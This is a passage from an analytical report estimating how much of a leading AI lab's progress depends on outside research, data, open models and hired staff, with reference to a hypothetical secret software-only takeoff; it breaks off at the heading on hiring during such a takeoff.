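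In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better models with the gains from better data. They replaced GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and replaced the OpenWebText dataset with UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers trained a program to select useful text for it. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models between 2019 and 2024 was unimportant.

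Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected such an effect because they trained every model on the same dataset. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI likewise suspects, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that most software progress may come from data quality, and adds that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

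The data argument affects s because a lab can get data in several ways. It can filter the web with its own methods, which is inside research, or with the methods behind collections such as UltraFineWeb, which is outside research in the ordinary sense. It can also buy data, for instance from a contractor whose experts write and grade examples. Purchased data come from outside, but they are a spillover only to the extent that they are worth more than the lab pays for them. A lab that went internal could keep buying data if it was willing to let suppliers see its orders.

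If most progress came from improvements in data, counts of famous papers are a poor guide to s and could overstate or understate it. Open researchers built the data collections in Patel and Han's experiment, which shows that public work on data was good enough to produce large gains. But it's unclear how much the frontier labs used that work, because they disclose little about their own data.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its pretraining

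Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the fullest figures from inside a frontier lab in his essay of 22 November 2026. They give the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models straight after pretraining, on a set of OpenAI's internal code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model among 2.1.

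In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi infers from the accompanying graph that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5, and then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 on. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. The graph may not be fully reliable, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the scores. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape may be an artefact of the measurement.

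None of these numbers measures algorithmic efficiency. A model can predict better because OpenAI found a better method or because it used more chips, and the company did not publish the compute behind each point. The long-term research that Pachocki credits for much of the steep stretch could include OpenAI's own ideas and ideas it read about and developed.

The study of the Transformer and Chinchilla ends in 2023, and the set of 809 models ends in March 2025, but the steepest improvement in OpenAI's record came in 2026. If much of that improvement came from private research, estimates of s based on the earlier years are too high for today's leading lab.

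One comparison points the other way. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, divided into tokens the same way, and reported 0.819. Zvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, placed that in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company had therefore come close to a recent OpenAI model, as one would expect if the methods were spreading or others were finding them too. But Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI and had special access to the test set, so its result is weak evidence of what an unconnected rival could do.

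### A range for the outside share

A rough estimate has to allow for outside ideas in both the shared and the private part of progress. Let p be the fraction of the gains from technique that spread across the field, u the fraction of those shared gains that the leader got from others, and v the fraction of its private gains that came from outside, for example with a new employee or through another company's teacher model. Then:

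s = p × u + (1 − p) × v

| Case | p | u | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.10 | about 0.4 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.20 | about 0.6 |

The two higher values of p come from data in the two comparisons by Mertens and colleagues. The lowest is a guess that allows for private progress since 2025. The values of u and v are also guesses, based on the assumptions that a leading lab publishes or separately invents some of what everyone uses and that most but not all of its private gains are its own work.

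For a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026, a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for s is defensible. Google DeepMind probably belongs in the lower half, since Google and DeepMind introduced many of the field's main ideas. The list of techniques and the compute savings gave figures above 80 per cent, which are higher than this range because they describe ideas that labs absorbed years ago and leave out unpublished work. Those figures show how high s could be for a young lab when its rivals publish freely.

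Another weakness of the range is that the evidence is about progress, which is an output, while s is a share of research input. The two shares are equal only if a unit of outside research helps the leader as much as a unit of its own research. Counting researchers across the field would not solve this, so s is best treated as a share of useful input, with each piece of outside work weighted by how much it helps the leader.

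A simple share also treats ideas as interchangeable. A lab that lost a random 40 per cent of its ideas would be set back far more if the next Transformer was among them. If gains are as concentrated as Gundlach and colleagues found, an average over a decade is a poor guide to any particular year. The share s also does not measure whether the lab would have had the same ideas itself.

The result also depends on when the takeoff is assumed to begin. AI already speeds up part of the work inside the leading labs, which raises their own research input before anyone would say a takeoff had begun. If s were 0.4 and the leader's own research then doubled in effective size while outside research stayed the same, the outside share would fall to 0.25.

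## Published papers and open releases as inputs to a lab

A published idea improves the leading lab's models only after the lab's own staff get it working, which takes people, time and chips. How much of these it takes affects how much the lab would lose if the papers stopped.

### From a paper to a frontier model

Someone at the lab first has to notice the idea. Researchers skim new papers, read the technical reports that accompany open models, and guess which claims will hold up. This takes staff time but hardly any compute. The number of AI publications to read is still growing, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

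Engineers then test the idea at small scale by writing it into the lab's own code and training two small models, one with the change and one without. The baseline is the lab's current recipe, which is often better than the one in the paper and may already include a similar trick. Many ideas fail at this point, before the lab has spent much on them.

An idea that passes goes on to larger tests, because a gain can shrink as models grow, or increase, as the Transformer's did. If a lab tests an idea at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute of its next big training run, the three tests together use about 11 per cent as much compute as the run itself. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) cites two estimates that about 80 per cent of the compute behind a leading model goes to research and development, and the rest to the final run. On those figures, a lab has four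 times the final run's compute for research, enough to take about 35 ideas through all three tests if it used that compute for nothing else.

The last step is to integrate the idea. Engineers adapt it to the lab's chips, data and software, check that it doesn't conflict with other recent changes, and include it in the next big training run. Even a lab that instantly understood a rival's method would have to wait for that run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes, for the sake of argument, that the wait is about three months.

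A published paper saves its readers the work of finding the idea, including the failed attempts that came before it, but they still have to run the tests themselves. Epoch AI points to MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can copy whatever others publish but still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

In a software-only takeoff, automated researchers could read papers and write code using very few resources, but they would still need chips for the larger tests. Outside ideas would compete with the leader's own for test runs. A paper would then be worth most to the leader if its authors had already tested the idea thoroughly on their own chips, because the leader could skip some tests.

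### Documented cases of adoption

OpenAI has documented its use of PyTorch and FlashAttention, both developed outside the lab. In January 2020 it announced it was standardising on PyTorch, a free toolkit for training neural networks that Facebook's researchers developed. It said the change had cut the time needed to try some research ideas from weeks to days. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, and wrote in their model card that it had trained them using PyTorch and FlashAttention.

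Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released FlashAttention in May 2022. The usual software for Transformers stored the whole table of comparisons between tokens in the chip's large but slow memory. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in fast memory, keeps running totals, and gets the same answer without storing the full table. In the original tests, it trained GPT-2 about three times as fast as one common implementation, but only 1.7 times as fast as a better-tuned one from Nvidia. Meta used part of the method in its first Llama model, released nine months after the paper. We can safely infer that OpenAI also uses FlashAttention or something like it in its closed flagship models, since it is unlikely to train those less efficiently than the models it gives away.

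The history of the Muon optimiser, an alternative to Adam for adjusting a network's weights, shows more of the testing. Adam scales the change to each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in late 2024 for a public contest to train a small, GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, and it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35.

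Nobody knew whether the gain would last in bigger models. In February 2025 Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reported that Muon needed two adjustments to work at larger scale, and that it then matched Adam with about half the training compute. When Moonshot next tried it on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, some of the numbers inside the attention layers grew dangerously large, so the company added a step to cap them. It released the model in July 2025. Muon had gone from a hobbyists' contest to one of the largest open models in about nine months, and Moonshot had paid for most of the work. OpenAI later hired Jordan, so it may well use Muon too, but that is a guess.

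DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published two methods in 2024 that spread quickly among open developers. The first, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens while it writes, which cut that storage by 93 per cent compared with DeepSeek's previous model. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2. The second, GRPO, simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the second network that earlier methods usually trained to predict how well the model should do on each problem. Instead, the model answers the same problem several times, and GRPO rewards the answers that beat the group's average. The French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, in June 2025.

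The evidence that closed American labs adopted these methods is weaker. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made advances Meta hoped to implement in its own systems, but this doesn't show that Meta did so. Epoch AI says that big labs still follow the academic literature, but gives no example of a closed lab using DeepSeek's methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very probably tested them, since the first tests take few resources. It is unknown whether they kept them, and they may already have had something as good.

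In April 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that its internal software for running models had begun as a copy of vLLM, a free program from Berkeley, which it had since changed heavily. Lambert says companies normally take an open tool, develop a private version and let the public one fall behind. He gives the example of large-scale reinforcement learning for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. No fully open recipe for this existed in May 2026. A lab with its own version of a tool depends less on outsiders because it can maintain the software itself.

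These cases overstate how much of the adoption is by open developers, because closed labs rarely disclose what they use. But they show that people outside the labs can produce useful work with very little compute. Neither FlashAttention nor Muon began in a frontier lab's training programme.

### How much labs and universities still publish

Leading labs had begun to hold back results well before 2025. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic told him that it published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. The CEO of another major AI company looked at Albergotti as if he were crazy when asked whether the company would publish its discoveries.

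Google DeepMind's new limits on publishing matter most for the supply of ideas, because so many of the field's common techniques came from Google. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (extract in Slashdot, 2025, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The embargo only delays papers, although the review may stop some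 entirely.

Meta has moved away from open releases, though not consistently. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, and one of his reasons was that the wider AI community would help improve Meta's own. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing its weights. According to Epoch AI, Meta said it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

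The Stanford HAI report shows the same trend across the industry. Of the 95 notable models it lists for 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 with fully open code, whereas the two groups were about equal in size in 2020. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models and universities produced one. The counts by producer are a poor measure of academic ideas, however, because they exclude methods such as FlashAttention.

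*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that they disclosed least about training data and training compute. Part of the fall may come from changes in measurement, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. The index also scores disclosures that would not help a rival train a better model, such as those about a model's effects after release.

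Chinese labs have continued to release open-weight models. Epoch AI's data include Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all released between December 2025 and April 2026. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic a fortune. Mistral also continued to release open weights, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Alibaba, however, made Qwen 3.6 Plus available only through an API.

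For a leading lab, the technical reports are more useful than the weights. The weights show how the network is built, but not how the developer chose the data or which training runs failed and why. Lambert calls the Chinese reports incredibly thorough and argues that they spare other Chinese labs some experiments. Publishing therefore lowers these companies' own costs, whether or not an American leader shares anything in return.

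### What a leader can learn from labs behind it

The labs that still publish freely are behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier, although the margins of error overlap.

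Other estimates range from three to seven months. The table combines several from Epoch AI with DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model, as reported in the Transformer newsletter's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months | Transformer |
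| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open models are probably further behind the leader than these estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. By that estimate, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months. All these estimates also compare open models only with released closed models, and leave out the stronger unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have.

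Followers can lag in capability without lagging equally in ideas, because they also have much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, that gap equals a factor of 1.3 in compute. Moonshot therefore got roughly nine times as much per unit of compute as OpenAI did. If efficiency triples each year across the field, the six months explain a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

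The leader could learn something from that factor of five if it came from better methods. But some of it may come from distillation, which means training on the output of stronger models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI's best guess, which it holds weakly, is that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. Anthropic would learn nothing from gains that came from Claude's own answers. Moonshot may also have tuned its model for the benchmarks, and the margins of error on the scores are wide enough to change the result by a factor of two or more.

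Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes this solely to careful selection of the training data. But Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3, from the same family, was trained partly through distillation, so data selection may explain less of the gain than Stanford HAI suggests.

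Followers can also help the leader by trying methods it would not. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes labs to gamble on unusual methods that might use far less of it. The leader would be risking a much bigger training run, so it has more reason to stick with a proven recipe and can wait to see which methods work. Lambert is more doubtful about what closed labs gain, since they are some months ahead and have probably already learned much of what the open reports contain. The two views are compatible if the leader learns nothing new from most open papers but can skip a large experiment because of a few. Epoch AI also doubts that followers innovate faster overall, because most of the biggest ideas, including the first reasoning models, came from labs with a great deal of compute.

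In a secret takeoff, the gap between the leader and other labs would widen quickly. Suppose the leader's software progress runs eight times as fast as before, the cautious median from Davidson and Houlden, while everyone else continues at the old pace. After three months the leader has made two years of ordinary progress and the others three months, so a four-month lead has grown to 25 months. By then the leader would have found many of the ideas in new open papers for itself, but not necessarily all of them, because researchers don't discover ideas in a fixed order, and a lab two years behind can still notice something simple that the leader missed.

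The leader would widen the gap further by withholding its models, because other labs could no longer train on their output. This would weaken outside models more than it would reduce the supply of ideas the leader can use, since distillation mostly helps followers catch up with what the leader already has.

### What comes back to a lab that publishes

A lab that stops publishing may lose improvements that others would have made to its ideas. Jee and Sohn (2023) studied such improvements in AI in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*. They collected 56,981 papers from leading AI conferences and journals between 2006 and 2016. Of these, 5,835 had an author at one of 86 listed companies that sponsored such conferences, including Microsoft, Google and IBM. For each company paper, they grouped all the later papers in the collection that cited it into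 a "knowledge spillover pool", then looked for patents, up to 2017, that cited any paper in the pool.

Such a patent can belong to the company that published the original paper, in which case the company has built on what outsiders added to its idea. More often it belongs to someone else. Jee and Sohn counted 146 follow-on patent applications by the original companies and 5,533 by outsiders, so the original companies filed only 2.6 per cent of the total.

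They used a Cox regression to test what raises the rate of patenting. The model has the form:

rate of patenting = baseline rate × exp(effect of the pool + effects of other factors)

The pool effect covers the number of citing papers, the proportion with an author in industry, and how closely their topics match the original. Ten more citing papers are associated with a 26 per cent higher rate for the original company and a 7 per cent higher rate for outsiders. A closer topic match also helps the original company more than outsiders, but a larger proportion of industry papers does not significantly favour either. Jee and Sohn conclude that a company can gain from publishing if it chooses papers that many researchers with similar interests will build on.

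The effect is larger for the original company in percentage terms, but it starts from a very small number of patents. If ten more papers cited each company paper, the estimates imply roughly 37 more patents for the original companies and 390 for everyone else. "Everyone else" is the whole world, so a single rival might still gain less than the publisher. But a leader that cares most about staying ahead could decide from these numbers to publish nothing.

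Patents are also an imperfect guide to research at a frontier lab. Companies keep many methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them, and a patent may cite a paper because the law requires it. About 19 per cent of the citations in the study were of a kind that calls an invention's novelty into question. Better papers may attract both more citations and more patents, without one causing the other. The study period ends before large language models, and the sample of listed companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Jee and Sohn show that ideas sometimes return to the firm that published them, but not how much this speeds up the firm's progress.

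According to Albergotti, IBM conceived the reduced instruction set, a simpler way to design processors, in 1975, but had no business use for it and set it aside. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and spent years developing it with government money. Chips of this type now run almost every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea entirely secret, Berkeley could not have done that work.

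Muon's history also suggests that a lab is slow to benefit from outside improvements to its published work. Muon took about nine months to get from its first use to a frontier-sized model, and that was a fast case in a fast field. Outsiders would keep improving on the leader's earlier papers for a while after it stopped publishing, and the leader could still read their work. It would therefore lose little by not publishing during a takeoff that lasts less than a year. The loss would be larger if secrecy began years before the takeoff, and the leading labs already keep much of their work secret.

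### Whether others close in response

The leader would lose much more if its rivals stopped publishing too. DeepMind's restrictions on publishing show how this can happen. OpenAI had built on Google's Transformer, but it was publishing little about its own best models by the time it overtook Google with ChatGPT. Google then wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. OpenAI's secrecy may not have caused the change on its own, since Google had a commercial reason to withhold ideas from any successful rival.

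University researchers might also become more guarded. *Getting Access*, a blog post about theoretical physics, reports that a recent workshop organised by physicists with ties to OpenAI held some sessions for academics only. Many participants reportedly feared that people connected to the labs would take their ideas and exploit them with models and compute that the academics could not use. This is hearsay from another field, but if AI researchers came to feel the same way, they would worry about a leader with a much stronger private model reading their work. They would still be more likely to guard unfinished ideas than to stop publishing, because academics publish partly to build their careers.

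Openness can also spread between rivals. After DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025, several Chinese companies followed, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models. Chinese labs share work mainly with one another, so they would have little reason to stop if a leading American lab stopped publishing, though a government might give them one. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Such sanctions would target the companies' business and would not by themselves prevent anyone from reading their papers.

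If only the American labs stopped publishing, the leader would still have university research and the Chinese reports. It would lose the published work of its closest rivals, who have enough chips to test ideas at nearly the scale the leader needs. But those rivals already publish little about their best methods, so much of what the leader still learns from them must come in other ways, mainly through the people it hires.

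## Staff who move between labs and from universities

A leading lab's closest rivals publish little about their best methods, but their employees know those methods, and many employees change jobs. Papers mostly report what worked, while a researcher who moves also remembers what the old lab tried and dropped, which settings kept a large training run stable, and which gains in small models disappeared in large ones. Someone who left recently may also know what the old lab plans to train next.

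### What people know that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that is hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and none had relied on published articles alone. AI research is easier to pass on in writing, because anyone with the code can run an exact copy. But the code contains only the final settings, without the reasons for them or the many settings that failed.

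A new employee who knows which ideas have failed can save a lab compute. Testing one idea at three scales, as in the earlier example, takes about 11 per cent as much compute as the next big training run, so someone who can rule out five ideas from experience saves more than half the compute for that run. The saving is much smaller if the ideas would have failed the first test anyway. In a software-only takeoff, chips are scarce and AI labour is plentiful, so knowledge of what failed could be the most useful thing a human hire brings.

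News of a rival's breakthrough can help a lab even without the details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something is possible, others put effort into it. OpenAI publicly announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and according to hearsay reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. If a rival instead keeps a breakthrough secret, gossip or a new employee may be the leader's only way to learn that it exists.

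Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a lab's work without hiring its staff. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system in seven months from a rough outline of the design. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that the copy scored about 80 per cent on one standard measure of accuracy, and the original about 90. The academics used about half as much compute, which may explain part of the gap.

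### Movement between the frontier labs

The largest count of moves comes from Zeki Data, a British data company whose figures Nolan reports. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. The table shows how many people each lab hired for every one who left, and how fast its research and engineering staff has grown since 2022.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Average staff growth per year |
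|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

At these average rates, roughly six in ten of the researchers and engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI would have joined within the past year. The estimate is rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods. Most of the newcomers probably don't know how a rival lab trains its models. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks as Anthropic's main sources of recruits, in that order. Someone from Stripe, a payments company, won't have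 trained a frontier model. Many of the Google recruits come from DeepMind and probably know much more about training one.

An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire also found that movement favoured Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, as to move the other way. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic was the smallest of the three and growing fast, so it had many jobs to fill and fewer employees who could leave.

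Zeki also describes a net loss of language-model specialists at DeepMind, but their number grew if two people joined the lab for every one who left. Specialists in language models and in multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left over the past year and 15.6 per cent of those who joined, so at that ratio about 31 arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind may still have lost experience, since Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

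Meta made the most concentrated attempt to buy know-how. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg often made offers himself to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought it unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025, including all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. The list relies on press reports, so it over-represents famous researchers and misses most ordinary moves.

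Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after the hiring burst. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the model doesn't show how much the new staff contributed. But the timing suggests that a lab may need most of a year to turn what new hires know into a finished model, at least when it is rebuilding its research team.

Other researchers leave to start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, a leading figure behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, had started Ineffable Intelligence earlier that year, with a first funding round of $1.1 billion. Founders take know-how away from their old lab, but they can also bring it back. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines and raised about $2 billion for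 it in July 2025. In January 2026 three of its senior researchers returned to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that another researcher, Lia Guy, was going there too. OpenAI regained people who knew its methods and had since spent about a year working on different ones.

### New researchers from universities

New PhD graduates usually know little about how to train a frontier model, but they bring research training, ideas that are circulating in academic groups, and often a deeper knowledge of one topic than anyone at the lab has. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011. The share who stayed in universities fell from 42 to 20 per cent. These figures count every kind of company as industry, so they do not show how many graduates joined frontier labs.

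The labs can outbid almost anyone for the graduates they want. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs. Elsewhere, hiring of new graduates in 2026 was about 65 per cent below its 2019 level at twelve large technology companies and about 76 per cent below at early-stage start-ups, according to SignalFire (2026). Those figures cover entry-level staff of all kinds and exclude the specialist AI labs. But the labs recruit many experienced engineers from the large companies, so fewer trainees now could mean fewer experienced recruits in five or ten years.

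Hiring professors can also reduce the later supply of talent. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. If so, a lab that hires a professor gains an expert immediately but may find fewer well-trained graduates to hire a few years later.

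A leading lab could stop recruiting from universities for six months with little effect on its research, because new graduates need time to learn and rarely know a rival's methods. Over several years of secrecy, though, it would lose a steady supply of people who don't already think the way its staff do.

### Trade secrets and the lawsuits so far

American law lets employees take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not their former employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The rule is easy to apply to copied source code, but harder to apply when an employee remembers that a certain method failed at scale. The law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, but employees can't unlearn it when they change jobs.

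California law, which covers the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, is unusually favourable to staff who change employers. Courts in some other states can restrict a former employee on the theory that the new job will inevitably lead them to disclose secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California rejects this theory and does not treat merely possessing a trade secret as misappropriation. The old employer has to show that the new one acquired, disclosed or used the information.

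xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to show this in the first big case between frontier labs. It sued OpenAI in September 2025. Its complaint pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to the judge's ruling as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI alleged that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. He denies wrongdoing. In a separate suit, a court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. This protected xAI's code but weakened its case against OpenAI, since Li never started work there.

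Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again, permanently, on 15 June. xAI had argued that OpenAI sought its secrets by asking Li to present his past work while recruiting him. Lin replied that such questions are routine and that employers could otherwise be sued whenever they asked a candidate about an earlier job (The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) quotes the ruling). But xAI's claims were not frivolous. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to make Musk's company pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

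Even in a stronger case, use would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't see whether a stolen file helped to train a model. Beck Reed Riden points to a 2019 dispute between the self-driving car makers WeRide and AllRide. An expert testified that AllRide could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after a WeRide employee left, and the court accepted this as evidence of copying. That inference would be much weaker during an AI takeoff, because a lab with automated researchers could make very fast progress without stealing anything.

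The other large case, Apple against OpenAI, is about hardware rather than model training. Apple has identified at least 481 alleged trade secrets (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI denies the allegations but agreed in October 2026 not to use the disputed information during the case. OpenAI has also accused a former employee, who returned to Apple after six months, of taking more than 100 confidential files. Neither company has proved its claims, and the trial begins in July 2027 (*Apple vs OpenAI* (2026)). The agreement shows that a lawsuit can restrict a company's use of particular information well before any verdict, though it does much less to stop engineers from using what they have learned about how to do the job.

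### What economists have measured

Employers can also try to keep people with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly survey data on college-educated men in the American computer industry, and found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the sample average. Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than people elsewhere, so the law is probably only part of the explanation.

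Changes in the law give cleaner evidence. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when a new antitrust law repealed an old ban. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states, and by about twice as much among inventors who specialised in a narrow field. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that mobility rose by about 11 per cent when Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015.

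More movement seems to spread ideas. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compared patents that inventors had filed before changing jobs with similar patents by other people. After hiring an inventor, a company cited that person's earlier patents about three times as often as would otherwise be expected. Almost half the increase came from the inventor building on their own earlier work, and this remained true for years, so much of the knowledge stayed with the person rather than spreading through the company.

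Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei estimated that a typical increase in how strictly a state enforces non-competes reduced the state's total patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the next ten years. That figure should not be applied to a secretive leader, because the legal changes slowed hiring at every company in a state, while a leader that stops exchanging staff with other labs leaves its rivals free to hire from one another. Ten years is also far longer than most software-only takeoffs would last.

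The finding about individual inventors applies better to frontier labs, which also hire specialists with rare experience. But patents are a poor record of these specialists' work because labs keep many methods secret. Engineers can also share code within a company more easily than a manufacturing skill. The studies of legal changes measured only modest shifts in mobility, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a company stops hiring altogether.

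Outside California, some AI researchers already must wait months before joining a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's staff in Britain had non-compete clauses of six months, or up to a year for certain senior researchers. By the time one of them could join a rival, their knowledge of DeepMind's work would be at least six months old.

### Hiring during a secret takeoff

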